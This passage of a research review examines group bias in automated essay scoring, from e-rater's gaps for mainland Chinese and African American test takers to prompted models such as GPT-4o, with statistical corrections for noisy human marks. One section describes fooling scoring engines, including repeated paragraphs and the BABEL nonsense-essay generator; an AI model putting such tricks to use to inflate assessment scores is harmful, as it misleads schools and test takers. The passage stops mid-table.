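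The real engines show the same trade-off. Training a separate model for each native language removed the overall difference but more than doubled the conditional one. Keeping only 34 features halved the conditional difference but raised the overall one, and lowered the correlation with human marks from .71 to .67. Loukina and colleagues do not think any of the definitions is more important in principle, but they say an engine that failed the conditional check would be unacceptable for a high-stakes international test.

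To choose the 34 features, they dropped every feature for which native language explained more than 3 percent of the variation among speakers with the same human mark. This is a version of differential feature functioning, which applies the logic of differential item functioning to an engine's inputs. It can help locate a problem, but Johnson and McCaffrey show that it can also mislead when analysts compare students with the same machine mark. If one of two features is biased, the unbiased one may look biased too, because the biased feature has distorted the machine marks. If both are biased by the same amount, neither will look biased.

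### Correcting for noise in the human marks

The conditional score difference treats one human mark as if it were the true score, which is a problem when groups have different averages. Suppose a marker gives a 5 to two essays, one from a group that averages 5 and one from a group that averages 3. Either mark could be a little too high, but the second is more likely to be, because true 5s are rarer in that group. Essays like the second are therefore weaker on average, so an engine that judges them correctly will give them lower marks on average, and the check will count this as bias.

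The two groups from the earlier example show how large the effect can be. Their average human marks are 1.0 apart, and their average machine marks are 0.8 apart. To compare students with the same human mark, the regression estimates how much the machine mark rises with the human mark within a group, and then removes the part of the gap that this slope explains. The slope is the covariance of the two marks, 0.6, divided by the variance of the human marks, 1.0:

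Gap that remains = 0.8 − 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.20

The engine satisfies separation, yet it seems to favor the stronger group by a fifth of a standard deviation. The slope is too low because a quarter of the variance in the human marks is only marker error. Errors-in-variables regression subtracts that quarter before it divides, so the slope becomes 0.6 / 0.75, or 0.8:

Gap that remains = 0.8 − 0.8 × 1.0 = 0

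As with PRMSE, the amount to subtract comes from a sample of responses that two people marked independently. Half the average squared difference between the two marks estimates the error variance.

With more than two groups, the regression has this form:

M = β₀ + β₁T + β_g + error

Each β_g is the number of marks that group g gains or loses compared with a reference group, among students with the same true score. A Wald test then checks whether all of these coefficients, taken together, could be zero.

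The correction probably matters for the speaking test. Among test takers with the same human mark, the real engine marked German speakers 0.16 higher than Spanish speakers, and Japanese speakers 0.33 lower. But the marks of two human markers correlated at only .66 on this test, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that an unbiased engine would have shown gaps of about +0.14 and −0.20. If so, most of the apparent advantage for German speakers came from noise in the human marks, though the engine probably did mark Japanese speakers somewhat too low.

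In this form, errors-in-variables regression tests for a constant gain or loss, so it could miss an engine that scored a group's best writers too low and its weakest too high. It also assumes that markers are equally consistent for every group. If they disagree more about the work of English learners, the correction for those students will be too small.

Johnson and McCaffrey's second method is a structural equation model that estimates a separate line for each group. It tests whether the slopes, the starting points and the scatter around the lines are the same. This is closer to the full definition of separation, but the test relies on marks that roughly follow a bell curve. *Psychometric Methods to Evaluate Measurement and Algorithmic Bias in Automated Scoring* (Johnson, Liu and McCaffrey, 2022) describes an earlier method, which combines the human and machine marks as a substitute for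 the true score. Researchers have also begun to correct for noise when they test prompted models. An ETS table that The Hechinger Report published gives two gaps for each group, one raw and one adjusted for the randomness of human ratings.

### A test on three reading questions

Johnson and McCaffrey tried their methods on three questions from a large reading test for American middle school students. All three were about one passage on an animal's habitat and behavior. The first asked for one piece of evidence for a claim, and the second for two. In the third, students had to argue whether one of two positions was more persuasive. About 18,500 students answered each of the first two questions, and about 16,200 answered the third. One person marked each response, and a second person marked about 5 percent of them.

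The engine was deliberately simple. It recorded which pairs of adjacent letters appeared in a response, such as "tw" or "mo", and learned a weight for each pair from the human marks. It had no representation of words or arguments. Even so, its quadratic weighted kappas were .83, .77 and .71, all above the usual minimum of .70.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRMSE | .78 | .68 | .62 |
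| Wald statistic for group differences | 17.5 | 9.9 | 212.5 |
| Gap between Asian and American Indian or Alaska Native students, in standard deviations | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| The same gap in marks | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

Violations of separation were statistically significant on all three questions in the structural equation model, and on the first and third in the regression. With this many responses, even a trivial gap can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more. On the first two questions, the largest gap between any two groups was about a twentieth of a mark, which is negligible.

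On the third question, which was marked on a four-point scale, Asian students scored 0.22 of a mark higher than American Indian or Alaska Native students whose answers had the same true score. Compared with the average student, Asian students gained about 0.11 of a mark, while Black, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Hawaiian or Pacific Islander students each lost between 0.08 and 0.12. Hispanic students lost 0.06 and white students gained 0.04.

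The researchers then looked for the letter pairs that contributed most to the largest gap. The top five were "pr", "ua", "id", "tw" and "mo". Four of them occur in words from the question, which included the phrases "two distinct sides" and "more persuasive". Asian students repeated the question's words more often, and the engine gave them higher scores for it. They also used a wider range of letter pairs, 127 on average against 82 for American Indian or Alaska Native students. Since the weights were more often positive than negative, this added about 0.07 of a mark, roughly a third of the gap.

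This doesn't quite prove that the reward was construct-irrelevant, because a student who repeats the question's words may be copying or may be setting out an argument clearly. Johnson and McCaffrey leave that judgment to subject experts. But the regression controlled for the true score, so the engine was giving these words more credit than human markers thought the answers deserved. Adding a penalty for group differences during training removed most of the gap but made the scoring somewhat less accurate.

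The researchers do not propose a general limit for the corrected gaps. Following ETS's guidance, they say the limit should depend on how much the question counts, what is at stake and whether a human also marks the work. A gap of 0.32 would be hard to defend on any test with consequences. The engine tested reads only pairs of letters, and few companies would use such an engine, so the result is weak evidence of how more capable ones behave.

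### The assumption that human marks are fair

All these tests assume that the human marks are fair. For the corrected tests, part of this assumption is true by definition. If a program assigns markers at random, students with the same true score will get the same human marks on average, whatever their group. This holds even if every marker is prejudiced, because the prejudice is then part of the true score.

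An engine that copies a prejudice shared by the markers therefore passes these tests, just as it gets ideal agreement figures. An unprejudiced engine can fail them because the tests treat the markers' scores as correct. If all markers take half a point off essays by English learners, an engine that marks those essays correctly will appear to favor English learners by half a point, and a program that follows the statistics will wrongly adjust the engine's scores to match the markers'.

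Johnson and McCaffrey therefore want programs to check the human marks before they test the engine. A common method is to mix into each marker's pile some responses that several experts have already marked, and see whose marks differ from the experts'. This can identify a marker who is unusually harsh on one group. If responses are assigned to markers at random, a few such markers will mostly add noise, as long as the rest are fair. But the method cannot reveal a prejudice the experts share.

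## Group bias found in engines trained on human marks

Most studies of bias in trained engines treat human marks as the standard and look for groups whose machine marks differ from them. E-rater, the ETS engine that adds up weighted measurements of an essay, has the longest record of such studies. In 1999, ETS researchers reported that it gave Chinese speakers higher marks than human markers did, and Arabic and Spanish speakers lower ones. Later engines have also shown gaps, sometimes in the opposite direction.

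### Essays from mainland China

*Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2014) summarizes a 2012 study of a newer version of e-rater on the GRE, an exam for applicants to American graduate schools. Each test taker wrote an "issue" essay, which takes a position on a general topic, and an "argument" essay, which criticizes someone else's reasoning. For most groups, the human and machine averages were almost identical. The main exception was test takers from mainland China. On the issue essays, e-rater gave them an average of 3.74 out of 6, and human markers gave them 3.29.

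Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, a collection of ETS research, include results for issue essays from 2009 and 2010. In this selection, a positive difference means that e-rater gave the higher marks:

| Group | Test takers | Human average | e-rater average | Standardized mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
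| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| Korea | 1,008 | 2.81 | 2.84 | +0.02 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| White (US) | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |

The figure for mainland China is nearly seven times the usual limit of 0.10. It slightly overstates the gap, because the gap is divided by the standard deviation of the group's human marks, which was unusually small. But a gap of 0.45 of a mark is still large on a six-point scale.

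African American test takers lost more on the argument essays, where humans gave them an average of 3.3 and e-rater gave them 3.1. In another ETS evaluation, this gap was up to 0.18 of a standard deviation. On these essays, e-rater agreed with a human marker about as well as a second human did. An engine that agreed this well and also satisfied separation should have shown almost no gap, so differences in writing quality are unlikely to explain this one.

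ETS decided not to use e-rater to set GRE marks. A human gave the mark, and a second human read the essay if e-rater's score differed from it by more than half a point. ETS expected 41 percent of issue essays and 47 percent of argument essays to need a second reader.

Bridgeman and colleagues suspected that coaching schools in mainland China were teaching students to memorize long, grammatical passages that would fit almost any topic. E-rater failed to detect that such passages were beside the point, which human markers notice. The gap between e-rater's marks and human marks was smaller on the argument essays, where a general passage is harder to work in, and there was no such gap for Taiwan, which shares a language with the mainland. Both facts support the explanation. But according to The Hechinger Report, the 2012 study also found that e-rater inflated TOEFL marks for students from Korea,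 Taiwan and Hong Kong, which mainland coaching schools can't fully explain.

### Why the marks diverged

In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e-rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) examined the essay features e-rater measures to find out why its scores differ from human scores. By e-rater's measures, test takers from mainland China wrote longer issue essays than test takers as a whole, with more errors but better organization and more sophisticated vocabulary. Five expert markers then rescored 403 essays drawn from those on which e-rater and the original markers disagreed most. An early summary of the work appears in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection.

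The experts seemed to follow conditional rules, while e-rater simply adds up its weighted features. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an engine uses this formula, with each feature in standard deviations from the average:

mark = 3.5 + 0.6 × length + 0.2 × vocabulary − 0.3 × errors

The engine gives 3.05 to an essay of average length and vocabulary with errors 1.5 standard deviations above average. A human marker who follows the rule "no more than 3 if errors often obscure the meaning" would agree. A second essay has just as many errors, but its length is 1.5 standard deviations above average and its vocabulary is 1 above. The engine gives it 4.15 because its length and vocabulary offset the errors, while the human marker still gives it a 3.

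Neither the formula nor the rule uses nationality, so the engine favors a group only because more of its members write long, ambitious essays full of mistakes. The ETS summary concludes that e-rater was too lenient on language errors, overvalued length and sometimes undervalued content. *An Annotated Bibliography of Writing Assessment* (Haswell, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar conclusion from the 2012 study, that for certain groups e-rater gave higher marks than humans did to well-organized essays with flawed grammar.

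Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, offers another explanation, based on which errors the software can find. Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, detected only about 40 percent of errors with "a" and "the" and about 25 percent of errors with prepositions, but was much better at spotting nonstandard verb forms. Perelman argues that missed article errors may have raised the marks of Mandarin speakers, while the verb forms of African American English lowered the marks of African American students. The explanation for African American students is plausible, but the one for Mandarin speakers is hard to square with the GRE results, in which Mandarin speakers in Taiwan gained nothing.

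### Gaming the stand-ins

A proxy for quality works as long as students are not trying to produce it for its own sake. Perelman compares it to a wall of books in a house, which usually means the owner reads a lot, although an interior decorator can also buy books by the foot.

ETS tested this weakness in an experiment published in 2001. It told 27 people, including linguistics professors and students, how e-rater worked and asked them to write essays that would fool it. E-rater gave a higher mark than human readers in 26 of 30 attempts to inflate the mark, but a lower one in only 10 of 24 attempts to reduce it. One of the most effective tricks was to repeat paragraphs several times. On the 63 essays in the study, the two human readers' marks correlated at .82, while e-rater's correlated with theirs at only about .4. ETS later added filters for repetition and off-topic writing.

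In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built BABEL, a program that takes one to three keywords and generates an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense. One essay included the claim that "theatre is the most fundamental analysis of human life", followed by passages on gamma rays and pendulums. Perelman submitted 38 BABEL essays to ETS's paid practice site for the GRE, and all scored at least 4 out of 6. Sixteen scored 6, and 14 of those were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the site's limit.

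*Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018) describes ETS's response, a detector that flags BABEL essays, and acknowledges that BABEL is only one way to trick a scoring engine. Perelman objects that no student could run BABEL in an exam room. When researchers ignored the flag, the newer e-rater still gave the nonsense essays middling or high marks, including 5s for nearly all the essays in one set that was probably from the TOEFL.

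BABEL shows that e-rater could not recognize meaning, but not that many students got unearned marks, because real essays with long words and full paragraphs usually make sense. Coaching is the more realistic worry for fairness. If one group of students can afford to learn which features raise the engine's scores and another can't, the scores become biased in favor of the first group.

### A neural engine and American school essays

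People don't choose the features a neural network uses, so researchers have to look for bias in its marks or its internal numbers. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) examines both. Kwako and Ormerod work for Cambium, the contractor that scores New Jersey's tests. They fine-tuned XLNet, a language model that can handle long texts, on persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, and tested it on 10,356 other essays. Its overall quadratic weighted kappa with the final human marks was .864, compared with .745 between two human markers.

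When the essays were reweighted so that the groups being compared had the same distribution of human marks, the engine's marks were, on average, 0.06 of a standard deviation higher for girls than for boys and 0.07 lower for Black students than for white students. Both gaps were statistically significant and widened differences already present in the human marks.

The estimates for English learners and for students from poorer families were larger, at −0.10 each, but not statistically significant. The lack of significance is weak grounds for ruling out bias. On all 11 essay questions with a separate estimate for English learners, the engine marked them lower than other students with the same human mark, by 0.09 to 0.37.

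However, noise in the human marks could account for much of this. The study matched students on human marks, and when those marks are noisy, even an unbiased engine will appear to favor whichever group writes better. If the final marks have a reliability of roughly .85, about that of the average of two markers, a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups' human marks would produce an apparent gap of 0.07 or 0.08. Kwako and Ormerod did not use a method that corrects for this, so their results are compatible with a small real bias or with none.

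They also tested whether the engine had learned information about students' groups. They froze the network after it had learned to mark, removed its final layer and trained a new one to predict a student's group from the same internal numbers. For nearly every question and group, the predictions were slightly to moderately better than chance, with kappas below .4. On one question, about distance learning, the new layer identified English learners with a kappa of .75.

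This result is easy to overinterpret. English learners get lower marks on average, so any numbers that predict the mark will also partly predict who is an English learner. The researchers did not control for that. The presence of this information also does not show that the engine used it in marking. Separate XLNet models, used only to predict a student's group from the essays, did best on English learners and students from poorer families, so the text does contain some information about these groups that an engine could use.

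### How much data on a group is enough

An engine might mark a group badly because it was trained on too little of that group's writing. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, tested this on 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test, which markers score from 0 to 2. For each question, they fine-tuned BERT separately on four training sets of the same size: English learners only, other students only, the natural mixture (about 15 percent English learners), and equal numbers of both.

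They then compared the gap between the two groups' average marks with the gap that human markers had found. These are the median gaps, in marks:

| English learners' responses per question | About 30,000 | About 1,000 | About 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Human markers | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Engine trained on the natural mixture | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Engine trained on equal numbers | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
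| Engine trained on other students only | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Engine trained on English learners only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

When engines were trained on about 30,000 responses, the mix of students in the training data made little difference. Even an engine trained on no English learners' responses almost exactly reproduced the gap in human marks between English learners and other students. The only statistically significant distortions of that gap occurred with about 200 training responses, in the engines trained on equal numbers from both groups or on English learners only.

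The result for 1,000 responses is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test could not have found a significant bias. Guo and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is based on the size and direction of the change on each question. With only five questions, its p-value can't fall below .06, even if the engine widens the gap on all of them. The changes were small, though, which is better evidence than the test.

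At the smallest scale, the problem may be too little data of any kind. The researchers cut all four training sets to the number of English learners' responses, so an engine in the last column had at most about 200 answers to learn from. Its median accuracy was about 76 percent with the natural mixture, down from 93 percent in the first column, and only 54 percent when all the answers came from English learners. On at least one question, the engine trained only on English learners' answers gave both groups the same average mark, but probably only by giving nearly everyone the same low mark, since few of its training answers deserved full marks.

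Raising a group's share of the training data until it equals everyone else's, a common remedy, did not help in this study and did some harm when data was scarce. But the study measured accuracy only for all students together. An engine could reproduce the average gap and still make more mistakes on English learners' answers, as long as the scores that were too high and too low cancelled out. The study also used short science answers, in which markers are supposed to ignore the quality of the English.

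### Eleven first languages

Markers of language-test essays assess the quality of the English, so it is harder to tell a fair difference in scores between groups from a biased one. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3, an openly available language model from Google, on 480 essays from two TOEFL questions, then used it to score 12,100 essays from eight other questions. These essays date from 2006 and 2007, with 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data include only a low, medium or high rating for each essay, not the exact human mark.

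The engine put 78 percent of the essays in the right band and had a quadratic weighted kappa of .702, just over the usual minimum. Within each band, however, its marks depended on the writer's first language. This table gives the average offset from other essays in the same band, in standard deviations, alongside two possible explanations:

| First language | Offset | Essays in the training set | Share that humans rated high |
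|---|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 26 | 61% |
| French | +0.32 | 23 | 42% |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 13 | 58% |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 52 | 42% |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 9 | 36% |
| Italian | −0.01 | 5 | 28% |
| Telugu | −0.10 | 7 | 32% |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 83 | 25% |
| Arabic | −0.24 | 30 | 18% |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 50 | 17% |
| Korean | −0.34 | 56 | 23% |

Among essays that humans rated high, the engine gave lower ratings to 48 percent of those by Japanese speakers and 14 percent of those by German speakers.

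A shortage of training essays does not explain the pattern. Chinese speakers had the most essays and still came out low, while Korean and Spanish speakers had similar numbers and opposite offsets. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between offset and number of training essays was −.43, which is in the wrong direction for that explanation and not statistically significant.

Gayed leaves two explanations open. The engine may respond to writing habits that are associated with a first language and that the rubric neither rewards nor penalizes. Or the offsets may partly reflect real differences in quality, because each band is wide and German speakers' "high" essays may be better than Japanese speakers'. The last column of the table supports the second explanation, because the offsets have a correlation of .94 with the share of essays that humans rated high. If a group writes better overall,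 its essays will tend to be nearer the top of each band, and an accurate engine will score them higher than other essays in the same band.

If marks follow a bell curve and the human marks have a reliability of .85, the wide bands would lead even an unbiased engine to mark European-language essays higher than East Asian ones, by roughly 0.1 of a point in the low band, 0.15 in the medium band and 0.25 in the high band. The actual gaps were 0.21, 0.33 and 0.30. On these assumptions, the wide bands account for most of the gap in the high band but less than half of it in the other two, so some bias against East Asian writers seems likely.

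Gayed also cites an earlier experiment by Liu, Qi and Lu (2025), who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection. Their engine marked all four language groups in the test too high, German speakers the most, by 0.29 of a standard deviation. Two unrelated models favored German speakers, which suggests that the cause lies in the essays, but either of Gayed's explanations could still be right.

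### Why a low-scoring group can gain from mistakes

An inaccurate engine can, on average, help the students who already do worst, though people often assume it will hurt them. Errors can only raise the mark of an essay that deserves the lowest one, and can only lower the mark of an essay that deserves the highest. Score compression has the same effect across the whole scale.

Gayed's engine made mistakes of this kind. It moved 42 percent of low essays up and 27 percent of high essays down. Of the medium essays, it moved 11 percent up and 4 percent down. If these rates had been the same for every first language, Arabic speakers, with 27 percent of their essays in the low band and 18 percent in the high band, would have gained about a tenth of a band on average. German speakers, with 1 percent low and 61 percent high, would have lost 0.13 of a band. A comparison of group averages would then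 have wrongly indicated a bias in favor of Arabic speakers.

The gain would also have been misdirected within the group, because it would have gone to Arabic speakers who wrote weak essays, while the 199 who wrote strong ones would have faced the same 27 percent risk of demotion as anyone else. In a classroom, a mark that is too high can also harm the student, who may not get help as a result.

Mistakes can also be most common in the middle of the scale. Gurin Schleifer and Ariely (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found that engines did well on fully right and fully wrong short answers, but much worse on partly right ones. Human markers agreed with one another about equally well at every level. Fine-tuned models had the smallest drop in the middle, and it shrank as they were trained on more marked answers. Students who half understand a topic therefore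 get the least reliable marks, and any group with many such students will get more wrong marks than others, either too high or too low depending on the engine.

### Markers, data or features

The studies use different statistics, so their sizes are only loosely comparable, but the directions are informative:

| Engine and work | Group | Difference, in standard deviations | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
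| e-rater, GRE issue essays | Mainland China | +0.68 | Human marks |
| e-rater, GRE argument essays | African American | up to −0.18 | Human marks |
| XLNet, school essays | Black students | −0.07 | White students with the same human marks |
| XLNet, school essays | English learners | −0.10, not significant | Other students with the same human marks |
| Gemma, TOEFL essays | German speakers | +0.55 | All essays in the same band |
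| Gemma, TOEFL essays | Chinese speakers | −0.23 | All essays in the same band |

Chinese writers score high with e-rater and low with Gemma. Part of the contrast comes from how bias was measured, because Gemma's offset is relative to other languages and could be negative even if Gemma gave Chinese speakers higher marks than human raters did. But e-rater also inflated Chinese writers' marks on the TOEFL, so the two engines seem to respond differently to similar writing. It is therefore risky to assume that a finding about a group in one engine also holds for another.

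The results for Black students are more consistent. Three very different engines, including the one that Johnson and McCaffrey built from pairs of letters, gave them slightly lower marks than the human marks would justify. The gaps are small. Noise in the human marks could explain XLNet's gap, but it can't easily explain the other two.

Prejudice that an engine reproduces exactly from its markers would not appear in this table. Kwako and Ormerod's results are consistent with an engine exaggerating such prejudice, but also with one exaggerating real differences in writing. The evidence that too little data on a group causes bias is surprisingly weak. The language with the most data in Gayed's study was scored low, and Guo and colleagues found distortion only where the engine had little data on any group.

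The features an engine measures are the best-supported explanation for group bias, at least for e-rater. Researchers could see that Chinese test takers' essays were long, well organized by the engine's measure, and full of errors it penalized too lightly. The same explanation is plausible for neural engines, but nobody has yet shown which writing habits are responsible. In Gayed's case, a fairly easy next step would be to have a sample of the essays marked again independently, which would show whether German speakers' work really is better within each band.

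## Group bias found in general-purpose language models used as markers

Nobody fits a prompted model to human marks, so it can't pick up prejudice from past marking the way a trained engine can. But its standard of good writing still comes from associations it learned in the rest of its training. Suppose a rubric asks for "control of language" and the model has to mark the invented essay about phones, with its "to" for "too". The rubric doesn't specify how many marks to deduct for that slip. A trained engine would follow what markers did with similar slips, while a prompted model relies on those associations.

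Much of that training uses general text. According to The Hechinger Report, the model behind the first ChatGPT was trained on 300 billion words of books, articles and online writing, including racist falsehoods. Less obvious associations may matter more for marking. For example, if people online often mock a way of writing, a model can learn to link it with poor work. Developers then tune the model, usually with people's ratings of its answers, and the raters' tastes can affect which prose it rates highly. Tuning also differs between versions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one model family moved essay marks by up to 13 percent of the scale, so a bias in one version may be absent from the next.

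The prompt is the part a school controls. Its wording can change how much grammar or length affects the score. If it includes only three or five marked examples, whoever chooses them has a lot of influence over the scores.

### An extra deduction for Asian American students

The best-known result comes from ETS, where Johnson and Zhang (2024) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024. Their paper, *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*, appeared in *Scientific Reports*. The figures here come from a June 2024 draft that they shared with The Hechinger Report, and the published figures may differ.

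The researchers gave GPT-4o 13,121 argumentative essays from PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection. American students in grades 8 to 12 wrote the essays between 2015 and 2019. The prompt contained the rubric the human markers had used but no examples of marked essays. Neither the markers nor the model had any information about the students' race.

GPT-4o's average mark was 2.8 out of 6, compared with 3.7 from the human markers. It marked White, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 lower on average than the human markers did. It marked Asian American students about 1.1 lower, giving them an average of 3.2 rather than 4.3. Johnson and Zhang thought this extra penalty was not terribly large but too big to ignore, and they did not know what caused it.

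Asian American students were also the strongest writers in the collection, and they still had the highest average after the deduction. This suggests a rival explanation, which the article raises, that GPT-4o hardly ever gave top marks. Human markers awarded 732 sixes, while GPT-4o awarded three. On 1,221 essays, the humans gave a 5 and GPT-4o gave a 3. If GPT-4o marks strong essays down regardless of who wrote them, any group with many strong essays will lose more.

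### How much score compression can explain

In the earlier example of score compression, machine marks rose by only 0.8 for each point of true score. If b stands for this slope and the engine treats all groups alike, a group's loss differs from the average student's loss by:

extra loss = (1 − b) × (group's average true score − overall average)

Asian American students averaged 0.6 above the mean for the whole collection and lost about 0.2 more than the average student. Compression would account for all of this extra loss if GPT-4o's slope were about two thirds.

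A slope that low is ordinary. In *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, Rangel and Davalos (2026) had 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download, mark 1,000 essays from ASAP 2.0, a collection that extends PERSUADE. The models gave an average of 2.15 to essays that humans gave a 1, and 4.00 to essays that humans gave a 6. The machine mark rose by an average of only 0.37 for each human mark. Noise in the human marks makes this figure too low. Dividing it by .745, the agreement between human markers on these essays, gives a slope of about 0.5. Compression that strong would lower the marks of a group in the position of the Asian American students by 0.3, more than GPT-4o lowered theirs.

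GPT-4o was not among the 18 models, so this shows only that compression could be large enough. A better test is whether it also predicts what happened to the other groups. A reader's comment below the Hechinger article gives GPT-4o's average as a percentage of the human average: 73 percent for Black and Hispanic students and 77 percent for white students. With losses of about 0.9 in each case, these percentages imply human averages of roughly 3.3 and 3.9. The predictions in this table use a slope of two thirds, which reproduces the Asian American result exactly:

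| Group | Average human mark | Loss that compression predicts | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 4.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| White | about 3.9 | 0.97 | about 0.9 |
| Black and Hispanic | about 3.3 | 0.77 | about 0.9 |

Compression should have taken fewer marks from Black and Hispanic students than from white students, but all three groups lost about the same number. Compression therefore accounts for the apparent bias against Asian American students but leaves a small one, of about a tenth of a mark, against Black and Hispanic students. Its size is uncertain because the published figures are rounded, but its direction is consistent with the small gaps that researchers found for Black students in three trained engines.

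Another test of GPT-4o supports compression as the main cause of the Asian American result. In *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025) used about 5,200 unpublished essays from ASAP 2.0, which their organization, the Learning Agency, helped to create. Their prompt included an example essay for each mark and the percentage of essays that had received it. GPT-4o's marks averaged 3.10, and many were 3 or 4. It gave no sixes, although the prompt listed their share as 0.61 percent, or about 30 essays in a set of this size.

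This time, Asian American and Pacific Islander students were one of only two groups whose average mark from GPT-4o did not differ significantly from their average human mark. Compression can explain this too. The human average in the 1,000 essays that Rangel and Davalos drew from the same collection was 2.9, so GPT-4o probably marked a little high overall. An engine that marks high and also pulls marks toward the middle will raise the marks of weaker groups and leave those of a stronger group roughly unchanged.

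Burleigh and colleagues conclude that demographic bias was minimal, but their main tests can't establish that. They compared GPT-4o's average marks between groups and treated a difference as important only if it reached half a standard deviation, which is five times the usual limit for the gap between a group's machine and human marks. They acknowledge that the largest difference, 0.71 of a standard deviation between Asian American and Black students, may reflect the quality of the work, since human markers had found a difference in the same direction. They recommend comparing students whose work is of equal quality, which would be a better test.

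They also warn that compression can keep strong writers in low-scoring groups from getting the top marks a human would give them, with little effect on the group's average.

### Long essays and a possible remedy

Essay length also correlated less strongly with the 18 models' marks (median correlation .42) than with human marks (.73). The median model's marks were 0.52 higher than human marks in the shortest fifth of essays and 0.78 lower in the longest fifth.

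Differences in how engines weigh length may help to explain why their results for Asian American students differ so much. E-rater overvalued length and favored test takers from mainland China. The Hechinger Report also describes an engine, built on BERT for a 2021 competition, that gave Asian Americans higher marks than humans did on a reading test. If Asian American students tend to write longer essays, they would gain from an engine that rewards length and lose from one that gives it less credit than human markers do. Comparing students with the same human mark and essay length would test this. Even then, the human markers might be the ones giving length too much weight. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models which give it less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes.

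They also tried to correct the compression by combining the average mark from the three best models with the length of the essay, and using 100 human-marked essays to set the cutoff for each mark. The combined method gave a 5 or 6 to 71 percent of the essays that humans had marked that high, compared with only 9 percent for the best single model. A correction like this should shrink the group gaps that compression causes. But it rewards long essays, and because it fits the marks to human ones again, it could bring back any prejudice in those 100 marks.

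### Writers whom GPT-4o identifies as non-native

A model that can infer a student's demographics from an essay might use them in marking. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested this with GPT-4o and 5,592 PERSUADE essays on six topics. Non-native speakers of English wrote 561 of the essays. In separate sessions, GPT-4o labeled each writer's gender, labeled the writer's first-language background and marked the essay. The marking prompt included the rubric and three marked essays, and the researchers averaged the results of five differently worded prompts.

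GPT-4o called gender "uncertain" for about 92 percent of the essays, and differences in its marking by gender were close to zero. It gave a definite answer on language background for almost every essay and was correct about 82 percent of the time. Native speakers wrote 90 percent of the essays, however, so labeling every writer a native speaker would have been correct more often. GPT-4o did better than that only on the topic of distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native. This was also the topic on which Kwako and Ormerod could best identify English learners from the internal numbers of their trained engine.

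The researchers then compared marking errors for writers whose background GPT-4o had labeled correctly with errors for the rest. Adding up the coefficients of their regression gives these average errors, in marks:

| | Correct label | Wrong or uncertain label |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.71 | 0.37 |

When the label was correct, errors were smaller for native speakers and much larger for non-native speakers. Some baseline errors for single topics are negative, so the regression must distinguish marks that are too high from marks that are too low, but Yang and colleagues do not say which count as positive. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4o marked non-native speakers down.

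It doesn't show that identifying a writer changed the mark, either. GPT-4o labelled and marked the essays in separate sessions, so the label was not in its input when it marked. The same features of an essay could affect both the label and the mark. An essay with many typical learner errors is easy to label as non-native, and GPT-4o may weigh those errors differently from human markers. A non-native speaker who writes like a native speaker makes few of these errors, so the essay is easy to mislabel and there is little for GPT-4o to weigh differently.

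Compression could also produce some of the pattern. Correctly labeled non-native essays are probably the weaker ones, and correctly labeled native essays the more fluent ones, so the two groups differ especially widely in quality. But when the researchers compared writers with the same human mark, language background still explained 9.3 percent of the variation in error among the correctly labeled essays, and no significant share among the others. The 9.3 percent seems too large for compression and noisy human marks alone to explain.

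The pattern also varied by topic. It was statistically significant on three of the six topics and absent on two. On mandatory extracurricular activities, it was significant in the opposite direction. Of the 561 non-native essays, 374 were about distance learning, so that topic dominates the overall result. The other topics had between 26 and 60 each, too few to tell whether the reversal was real.

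### English learners in grades 3 and 4

Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, compared prompted models with a trained engine on essays by much younger students. Third and fourth graders in one American school district wrote the 541 essays in 2018, about national parks or crabs. English learners made up 32 percent of the third graders and 46 percent of the fourth graders. The trained engine was PEG, which descends from Page's 1960s program and now combines more than 800 language features with deep learning. The prompted models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

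Human markers gave each essay six marks from 1 to 5, for a total between 6 and 30. When the prompt contained only the task, the rubric and an instruction to reason step by step, the quadratic weighted kappa with the human totals was .30 for Claude and .46 for GPT-4o. The kappas rose to .69 and .72 when the prompt also described the students' grade level and included five marked essays. PEG reached .76. The fairness tests used only the best prompt, so their results may not apply when a teacher pastes in only a rubric.

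| Total mark | PEG | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
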